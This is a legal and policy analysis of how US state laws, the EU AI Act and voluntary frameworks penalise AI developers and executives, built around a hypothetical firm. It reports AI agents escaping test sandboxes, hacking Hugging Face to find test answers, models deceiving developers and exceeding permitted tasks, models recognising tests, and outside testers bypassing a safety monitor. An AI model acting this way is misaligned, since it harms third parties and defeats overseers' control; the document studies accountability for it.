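The case against SolarWinds and its security chief alarmed in-house gatekeepers when the SEC filed it, according to Jones Day's *SEC Dismisses Remaining SolarWinds Claims* (2025). American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders feared it would discourage security chiefs from documenting weaknesses. These fears are plausible, but they aren't evidence that anyone documented less. Researchers would need companies' internal records from before and after the lawsuit to measure that, and even those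 records wouldn't show the warnings that nobody wrote.

Evidence from hiring is also ambiguous. Constantin (2026), in *The AI cybersecurity war has a new front line star*, reports that pay for US security chiefs has reached seven figures. Some of this may compensate them for legal risk, but Constantin attributes the high pay to AI-related breaches that have made security a concern for company boards.

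Personal liability might even help a security chief who wants to be candid. Paine (2026), in *CISOs pressured to stay silent about cyber attacks need evidence-led governance*, describes pressure on security chiefs to keep attacks quiet. A chief pressured by an employer can now cite the Sullivan case as a reason to refuse.

Liability's effect on candor depends on what the law punishes. Suppose Tarn's safety lead discovers that the test is missing but has no power to block the launch.

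| What the law punishes | Safety lead who warns the chief executive in writing | Safety lead who says nothing | Chief executive who launches anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing about the violation and not stopping it | At risk, because the memo proves knowledge | Safer, because knowledge is harder to prove | At risk if someone can prove the warning arrived |
| Hiding the violation from a regulator | Safe unless they help to hide it | At risk if the silence causes Tarn to mislead the regulator | At risk only if they help to hide it |
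| Having the power to prevent the violation and failing to | Safe, and the memo helps show they tried | Probably safe, but with less evidence | At risk with or without a warning |

The objection that liability silences people is strongest against the rule in the top row. A law that instead punishes concealment and holds responsible the executive who controls the launch gives the safety lead a reason to write the memo. The chief executive gains nothing by avoiding the memo, since ignorance is no defense.

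The law is not entirely clear about when staying silent counts as criminal concealment. Sullivan argued that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC about the breach. The appeals court did not decide whether silence alone would have been a crime, because Uber did have a duty and the jury must have found that Sullivan caused the company's silence. A junior researcher at Tarn who stays quiet might reasonably want a clearer answer. A statute could provide one by limiting liability to people who lie to a regulator, destroy records or order others to stay silent.

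The European Union's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, makes boards approve and oversee their companies' security measures, and in serious cases national authorities can seek a temporary ban on a chief executive. A company could try to get around a similar rule for AI by giving a safety officer formal authority over launches while the chief executive still made the decisions. To find out who made them, investigators would have to look at what happened when the safety officer tried to stop a launch.

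## What can AI companies and their leaders be punished for today?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that penalizes a large frontier developer for breaking its own safety framework. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to fine developers under the EU's AI Act. All four laws penalize the company, and none provides for fining, banning or imprisoning a chief executive who overrules the safety officer to launch a model.

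### What the laws require

SB 53 is the template for the other two state laws, and the only one of the three already in force. Its text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a company must:

- publish a safety framework covering ten topics, such as capability thresholds and the security of model weights, and comply with it
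- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarizes its tests for catastrophic risk
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury
- make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework.

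A risk is "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

California's penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The penalty applies only to large developers, although smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents and publish a simpler report with each model.

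The statute excuses a company's false statement if it was made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. It has no such exception for violating the framework, so Tarn would have broken the law even if no single employee knew all the facts.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended version uses California's revenue threshold. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Attorney General can sue for these penalties, and the state's financial regulator has "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority," according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

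Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day with the same caps. Its main addition, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, is that from January 2028 large developers must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from relying on developers' own reports to checking them.

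The EU's AI Act requires more than publication. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, test their models, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Article 101 of the Act allows these fines only if the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently.

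| Law | Main duty | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Whistleblower protection | Penalty on executives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | Bars retaliation against safety staff, who can sue | No |
| New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | Much the same | Attorney General; financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | The state's general whistleblower law | No |
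| Illinois SB 315 (January 2027) | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Confidential reporting channels and protection from retaliation | No |
| EU AI Act (fines since August 2026) | Assess and reduce serious risks; report incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The EU's general whistleblower directive | No |

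### Models below the threshold

SB 53 covers a model only if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Legislators chose that threshold when it seemed a reasonable way to pick out the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If Kaplan's figures count everything the statute counts, SB 53 does not require Anthropic to publish a report on those models or to apply its legal framework to them.

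The other two states have the same problem. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California and New York. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses serious risks, a tenth of the American threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the Legislature can adopt them.

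### What a developer can do without breaking SB 53

A developer can change its framework, and SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish a material change and a justification. Suppose that, the day before a launch, Tarn deleted its promise to test the final version of each model. It could then release the model without the test and explain the change four weeks later. The statute does not require advance notice, though a court might refuse to recognize a change that nobody outside the company could see. Tarn would still have to summarize its risk assessments when it released the model, so an attentive reader might notice that the test was missing.

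The company can also promise less, because the statute lists the topics a framework must cover but sets no minimum for most of them. A promise to test "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break, unlike a precise one. Raising the fine for breaking a promise would make vague wording more attractive, so higher penalties would work best alongside minimum standards that companies do not write themselves.

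A third gap concerns models that break into other organizations' computers. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other parties' systems without authorization, and that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed testing incidents of their own. SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and another requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

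If a model hacks a stranger's server but injures nobody and does not deceive its developer, the incident fits none of these categories, so the developer would not have to report it under SB 53. The developer might still have broken a promise in its framework about containing models during tests. Amendments to the bill narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

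European law may cover such incidents, but this is disputed. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4, 2026, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover these incidents because it exempts research and testing before a product's release.

### Ten minutes of revenue

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal. At that rate, it takes in $1 million every ten and a half minutes and $3 million in about half an hour. The European maximum of 3% of annual turnover would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days' revenue. The actual cap would be lower for a company growing this fast, because the Commission uses turnover from the previous financial year.

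Tarn stood to gain $300 million by skipping its test. The table applies the expected-penalty formula to that decision, for a company of OpenAI's size. It includes two penalties that never took effect. New York's original act allowed up to $30 million for a repeat violation. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed a first penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The table assumes that this computing power cost $500 million.

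| Penalty for one violation | Maximum | Expected penalty at a 10% chance | Chance needed to outweigh a $300 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million | $100,000 | Cannot outweigh it |
| New York or Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | $300,000 | Cannot outweigh it |
| New York's original act, repeat violation | $30 million | $3 million | Cannot outweigh it |
| SB 1047, first violation | $50 million | $5 million | Cannot outweigh it |
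| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | $150 million | More than 20% |

Only the European fine could deter the violation by itself. The state fines would not be enough to deter it even if detection were certain. Illinois's audits may raise the chance that someone discovers a skipped test, but an increase from 10% to 60%, for example, would raise the expected penalty for a first violation only from $100,000 to $600,000.

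The "chance" in the formula also depends on whether the enforcer decides to sue. According to a comparison by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Illinois and New York expressly bar private lawsuits under their acts, and California lets only its Attorney General seek the civil penalty. If the one office that can sue is too busy or unpersuaded, nobody else can collect the penalty.

The Commission's power to bar a model from the European market could cost a company more than a fine. If a company with $50 billion in annual revenue earned a fifth of it in Europe, losing that market for three months would cost it $2.5 billion in revenue. But companies may doubt that the Commission would use this power, because a ban would also hurt the European businesses that use the model.

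Penalties this small also cost executives little as shareholders. Someone who owns 0.1% of a company loses about $1,000 when it pays $1 million, and about $1.5 million when it pays $1.5 billion. A state lawsuit could still hurt the company through publicity, lost customers or legal costs. But the laws limit the publicity. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymized totals, starting in 2027.

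### How many violations?

A cap "per violation" limits the total penalty only if the number of violations is clear. Suppose Tarn skips its test, releases the model, omits the test from its launch report and states publicly that it followed its framework. The Attorney General could count three violations: the breach, the incomplete report and the false statement, for a maximum penalty of $3 million.

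The number of violations could be higher. If each day the untested model stayed on the market were a separate violation, six weeks would bring the maximum penalty to $42 million. If each of five updated versions needed the same test, launching all five could mean 15 violations. With a 10% chance of Tarn having to pay, it would take 3,000 violations at $1 million each for the expected penalty to match its $300 million gain. Under the New York and Illinois caps, it would take about 1,000.

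Courts sometimes count violations this way under other laws. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over misleading marketing of surgical mesh. The penalty was $1,250 per violation, but the court accepted a count of more than 240,000 violations because the company had sent out so many misleading communications. A false statement in one safety report is harder to count as many violations, since the company publishes it once. A judge might also doubt that legislators who set a $1 million cap wanted a daily charge of that size.

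New York charges developers $1,000 for each day they fail to file a required disclosure, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. A developer that failed to file for a year would owe $365,000, which is less than four minutes of OpenAI's revenue.

"Subsequent violation" is also ambiguous in the New York and Illinois laws. It could include the second breach in a single lawsuit, or only a breach that follows an earlier judgment. Tarn's three violations would cost up to $7 million under the first reading and up to $3 million under the second. The states can also penalize the same conduct separately, so from 2027 one skipped test could lead to first-violation penalties of up to $1 million in each of the three states.

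### How the caps came down

All three states could have set higher penalties. The California Legislature's analysis shows that amendments cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its caps from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* shows that the final California law also dropped the earlier bill's yearly audits and gave companies 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours.

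There were respectable reasons to set lower fines. When she signed the original New York act, Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity." A large fine for breaking an unclear rule can push a company into useless precautions, and nobody yet knows which safety tests work best. SB 53's stated purpose is also mainly to inform the public and the government. A $1 million fine may be enough to make a company publish a document that costs little to write, but it is much too small to make the company delay a valuable product.

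### Protection for employees who report

SB 53 prohibits developers from stopping or punishing certain disclosures by employees. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is endangering public health or safety or has violated the act.

The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. At Tarn, the researcher who runs the biological weapons test would qualify. A product engineer who noticed the missing result might not. Amendments removed contractors from the bill, so an outside tester on a contract would not qualify either.

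An employee who suffers retaliation can sue under SB 53, but Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law* (2025) explains that the remedy is limited to court orders and attorneys' fees. This remedy does not replace the stock a dismissed researcher would have received. The researcher may be able to claim damages under California's general whistleblower law instead. SB 53 offers no reward for reporting, unlike the federal programs that seem to have brought more fraud to light.

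Illinois requires more of a company's internal reporting system. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes confidential channels for employees to raise safety concerns. The yearly audit could also let employees report concerns to someone outside the management chain. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* says the act regulates what auditors can see and what the company must publish about the results.

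### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page agreement on AI safety. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The text, as quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." It sets out four layers of checks:

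1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It also ensures that models do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** makes its own assessment of the controls.
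4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They also acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

As written, this is a better compliance program than SB 53 requires. The law asks a developer to describe its internal governance and its use of outside evaluators, but does not require an independent board committee or an audit. The four layers resemble the sentencing guidelines' elements on oversight, monitoring and response, but they do not cover discipline, pay, or the protection of employees who report problems.

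The accord has no penalty and no government enforcer. According to Mascellino, it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump, who called it morally binding, told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Atlantic Council, a think tank, argues in *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed. The chemical industry's experience with Responsible Care supports that view, because members could ignore the codes without losing anything.

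The promises could still acquire some legal force. A company that told customers or investors it had an outside auditor when it had none could face a claim for deception. If a company copied the four layers into its legal framework under SB 53, California could penalize it for breaking them. Companies have a small incentive to do this, because the framework must describe how the developer approaches "industry-consensus best practices," and the accord's signatories have agreed to write some. But a cautious lawyer might advise keeping the accord's promises out of the framework to avoid the risk of a penalty.

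### Attempts to reach executives

An individual would face SB 53's penalty only if they were the frontier developer and had more than $500 million in revenue. The law defines a frontier developer as "a person" who trains a frontier model, but statutes commonly use "person" to include companies, so the definition does not make a company's executives liable. A controlling shareholder counts as an "affiliate," but only for adding up the group's revenue.

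Older laws apply to people at AI companies as they do to people anywhere else. An executive who lies to federal investigators, destroys records or defrauds investors can go to prison. Joe Sullivan was convicted for this kind of conduct at Uber. But these laws punish dishonesty about a violation, so an executive who openly decides to skip a test, without lying to anyone, may not have broken any of them.

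In June 2026, Florida filed a lawsuit that names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Its case against Altman has to rest on something other than the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois, because those laws leave penalties to the states' own officials. US courts generally do not hold executives liable simply because of their position. A plaintiff usually has to show that the executive took part in the wrong or, in many consumer-protection cases, knew about it and had the power to control it.

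Naming Altman could therefore draw attention to what he personally knew and decided, which a lawsuit against OpenAI alone might leave vague. One drawback is that a chief executive is an attractive target for a state official who wants publicity, even if someone else made the decision. Another is that the company can usually pay for the defense.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar includes prison terms, which a company cannot serve on an executive's behalf. Deciding what prosecutors must prove is difficult. Requiring proof of knowledge would favor executives who avoid reading test results, while a rule like the one in *Park* could send someone to prison for an honest mistake about a new and poorly understood technology.

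Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a bill on hacking by AI agents, which existing law covers poorly. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. When a model breaks out of a test and enters another company's systems on its own, there may be no person who intended the access. For executives, the most important part of any new hacking law is who it makes liable. A penalty on "the developer" would normally apply only to the company, while a penalty on anyone who knowingly lets an unsafe agent run could apply to the executive who approved the test and the engineer who ran it.

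### Two ideas for a federal law

Anthropic and the Future of Life Institute have proposed very different approaches. Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill in October 2026. Under the draft, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a license, and the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

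The court requirement would protect companies from officials who block a product on weak evidence or for political reasons. But safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Proving an imminent catastrophe is hard when the company holds much of the evidence. It would be especially hard for Tarn's model because Tarn skipped the test that might have supplied the proof.

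The Future of Life Institute's model bill relies on strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful. If Tarn's model assisted an attack, victims suing for negligence would have to show that skipping the test was unreasonable. Strict liability would remove that requirement, though victims would usually still have to show that the model contributed to the harm. Tarn would therefore have a reason to look for dangers that no statute or framework mentions.

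One objection is that developers might hold back useful models because they can't predict or insure against what users will do with them. Another is that a disaster could cause more damage than a company can pay for. Suppose skipping the test raises the chance of a $10 billion disaster by five percentage points. That adds $500 million in expected harm, more than Tarn's $300 million gain, so Tarn should run the test. But if courts can reach only $1 billion of its assets, the extra liability costs Tarn $50 million on average, and skipping the test is still profitable. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap if insurers were willing to cover so large a loss and charged Tarn more for skipping the test.

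## Have safety frameworks changed what AI labs do?

Safety frameworks seem to have changed how some companies release their models. Several companies have added the kinds of safeguards their frameworks call for, and in September 2026 OpenAI held back a model that fell short in internal tests. The frameworks have done less to control what companies do with models before release. Companies have also sometimes interpreted unclear commitments in their own favor. This evidence comes from individual cases, because nobody has compared similar AI companies with and without a framework.

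### How much the frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a group that assesses how AI companies manage risk. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%; the median was 18%.

A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. The median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Banks have had both for decades, so the immaturity of AI safety research doesn't explain why so many of these companies scored zero.

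Much of the wording in these frameworks lets companies decide later what they will do. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and several measure risk relative to what competitors are doing. If two companies each allow themselves to match the other's risks, both can lower their standards without breaking a promise. Stelling and colleagues think current frameworks may be more useful for a company's own planning than for holding it accountable.

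A low score doesn't prove that a company is careless. The scores measure promises, so a company that tests carefully without promising to would score badly, and one that breaks detailed promises would score well. The criteria also come from industries that learned from decades of accidents.

From 2023, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as outside testing and protecting model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the companies on public evidence that they had kept these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was only a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have had good security but not disclosed it.

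The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, provides somewhat better evidence of changed conduct. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Many frameworks call for this response. But the companies might have added the safeguards anyway, since none of them wants its product linked to an attack.

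Bengio and colleagues also found that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, so a company could follow its framework exactly and still miss a dangerous capability. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that, according to the report, it is uncertain how well the frameworks work, and outsiders have done little to check whether companies follow them.

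### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on its new coding model. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to the report, OpenAI wasn't sure the model deserved the rating but could not rule it out, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests.

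Because of the rating, OpenAI monitored conversations for dangerous hacking requests, sent some of them to a weaker model, and required frequent users of the riskiest features to verify their identity. The monitor raised many false alarms. On deliberately difficult examples, only 24% of the answers it flagged were ones it was meant to catch. Annoying legitimate customers is bad for business, so the monitor is better evidence of a working framework than a written policy would be. However, outside testers found six ways to get past the monitor that worked on every sample request. OpenAI planned to fix these weaknesses but did not delay the launch, because it thought its other safeguards reduced the risk enough.

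The dispute was about different safeguards, those against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Under the Preparedness Framework, a High rating is also supposed to trigger these safeguards when the company uses the model internally on a large scale. OpenAI was checking internal use only after the fact, and it acknowledged that such checks could not prevent harm well enough to meet its standard for a formal report on internal safeguards.

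The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke California law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required misalignment safeguards. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law, SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said the model had not shown this autonomy in substitute tests, and that its internal experts agreed.

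OpenAI handled uncertainty about the two abilities in opposite ways. It applied the safeguards for hacking because it could not rule out the High rating, but it proceeded as if the model lacked autonomy while admitting that it had no robust test for it. The system card even reports "improved long-horizon autonomy" in simulated attacks, though the model may not have reached a dangerous level.

To its credit, OpenAI used the report it published with the model to disclose the ambiguity, but it could have amended the framework before the launch. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher, who wrote for the Midas Project, the AI writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

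Even if OpenAI broke the Preparedness Framework, it may not have broken the law. In February, Nolan described OpenAI's commitments as legally binding, but in July the same reporter called the Preparedness Framework voluntary. OpenAI has a separate Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53. To win a case, California would first have to show that the disputed promise was part of the framework required by SB 53 when OpenAI released the model.

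A court would then have to interpret the promise. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI. But they tend to read unclear laws that impose penalties in favor of the accused. It isn't settled which approach applies when a company writes a rule and the state penalizes the company for breaking it.

The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no penalty over the model has become public. OpenAI said it would make its intended meaning clearer in future versions of the framework.

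### Promises at other companies

Gallagher lists similar cases at three other companies. The Midas Project looks for broken promises and made some of these accusations itself, so the list doesn't show how often companies keep their promises.

| Company | Promise | What happened | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Evaluate a model again after a material increase in performance | In February 2026, it updated its Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1% | The older model's evaluations still applied, and Google had done additional ones |
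| xAI | Not deploy a model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK | A week after making the promise, it released a coding model that scored 71.9% | The limit did not apply to a coding model |
| Anthropic | Pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds | It dropped the promise in February 2026 | It could not make such commitments alone while competitors pressed ahead |

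The xAI case is the clearest because the promise included a number outsiders could check. A later xAI model scored 49%, just within the limit. xAI may have made the model more honest, trained it to do well on this test, or been lucky.

Anthropic's case shows that a strict promise can put pressure on the people who apply it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities," though he doesn't think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. His account is evidence that the policy had force, because a meaningless promise wouldn't have created this pressure. When a promise becomes hard to keep, a company can delay its product, decide that the model is safe enough, or change the promise. Anthropic eventually changed the promise, and no law stopped it from doing so.

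### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. California says about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face's investigation indicated that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets.

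The main cause of the incident was an unreleased internal OpenAI research model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* says the models were running with reduced safeguards. Careful testers often reduce safeguards, but this makes the test more dangerous, so the company has to rely on containment and monitoring. A framework that calls for tougher capability tests can therefore increase the risk of an accident unless it also sets strict rules for running them.

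OpenAI's staff could have acted earlier. The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* says that teams saw agents misbehaving in late May but failed to raise alarms. In an ordinary compliance program, this would be a failure of internal reporting. Better capability thresholds would not have helped if the people who saw the problem didn't report it.

The hack also raised the question of whether OpenAI's models had reached "Critical," the level above High in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had pledged to "halt further development" of any model that reached this level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that several safety experts thought the models qualified. But Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, noted that the definition left room for argument about how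 serious the security flaws had to be. OpenAI did not answer questions about whether the models were Critical.

OpenAI did take some of the steps that a Critical rating would have required. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the company had deactivated the research model and restricted access to it. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks and introduced controls that added an average of 20% to the computing cost of parts of training. But OpenAI had just lost control of its agents and might have done the same without a framework. It also said the controls were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically."

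OpenAI also promised to alert staff to problems within 30 minutes and to pause work automatically if nobody resolved them, according to CyberScoop. It will run its safety tests on models it doesn't plan to release. The company found that the settings it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold, so it already had helpful protections that it had not used in these tests.

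The February dispute now looks more important, because it too was about protecting against a model inside the company. But the missing safeguards might not have prevented the hack, because GPT-5.3-Codex was a different model and rules for everyday internal use might not have covered a special test with reduced safeguards.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose the hack, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI disclosed it anyway, on July 21. This is weak evidence of a commitment to openness, because Hugging Face already knew about the attack and could have announced it at any time. OpenAI's decision to let METR and Redwood Research investigate is stronger evidence, even with the limits it placed on their report.

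In August, OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing. The company may have learned from the incident. It also had a competitive reason, since it was already paying for stronger controls and the extension would make its rivals pay for them too.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the hack in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. On November 16, the state sued. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes these allegations, which no court has ruled on:

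- OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.
- It ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped.
- It misled customers and the public about how securely it tested its models.
- It admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
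- It obstructed the investigation by withholding details and answering subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages.

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said the company would continue to work constructively with the Attorney General's office.

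The count of more than 80 incidents is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted. Some may have been minor, and careful monitoring raises the number recorded. The state's more specific complaint, according to Xinhua, is that OpenAI made only 27 of them public. If the undisclosed incidents were similar to those 27, customers and regulators had a misleading picture of how often containment failed.

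The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The complaint's title cites only these two laws, not SB 53. SB 53 could still come up indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, and plaintiffs can often prove a claim under it by showing a breach of another statute. The allegation that OpenAI broke its internal policies might describe a breach of SB 53 if those policies were part of the framework that SB 53 requires.

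The hack doesn't fit SB 53's definitions of a critical safety incident, but the state can use the older Unfair Competition Law, which covers misleading statements whether or not a safety framework is legally binding. This gives companies a reason to keep even voluntary promises, but also to say less about safety in public.

The state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total again depends on how the court counts violations. If the court found 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI organizations that the state is suing, the penalty would be $400,000, less than the maximum for one violation of SB 53. If it instead counted a misleading statement to each of a million customers as a separate violation by each organization, the penalty could reach $5 billion. The court is unlikely to choose either extreme.

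A court order could affect OpenAI's conduct more than the fine. The state wants the court to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and give up any profits from them. A judge could, for example, prohibit certain tests until the company improves its monitoring. OpenAI could not revise a court order on its own, as it can a voluntary policy, and breaking the order could bring further penalties.

The complaint names no individual. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and "Does 1–100," a standard placeholder for people or companies that the state may identify later. The state blames an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety, but does not say which executives created it or approved the tests. By contrast, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable in its separate lawsuit over harm from ChatGPT.

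When California attorney general Rob Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. The Hugging Face hack happened less than a year later. A committee that reviews models can miss dangers in the testing process, especially if staff do not report them.

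### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

Later that year, internal safety tests did lead OpenAI to shelve a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do.

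OpenAI's decision meant giving up a major launch, so it is some of the best public evidence that an internal check can affect business decisions. It is harder to say why this check had an effect.

The threat of an SB 53 penalty is an unlikely explanation, since $1 million is trivial compared with the revenue from a leading model. But OpenAI faced other legal risks. California was investigating it, and since August the European Commission had been able to restrict models or impose much larger fines. If GPT-6.1 Astra had caused another incident, OpenAI would have had to explain why it released the model despite warning signs in its own tests.

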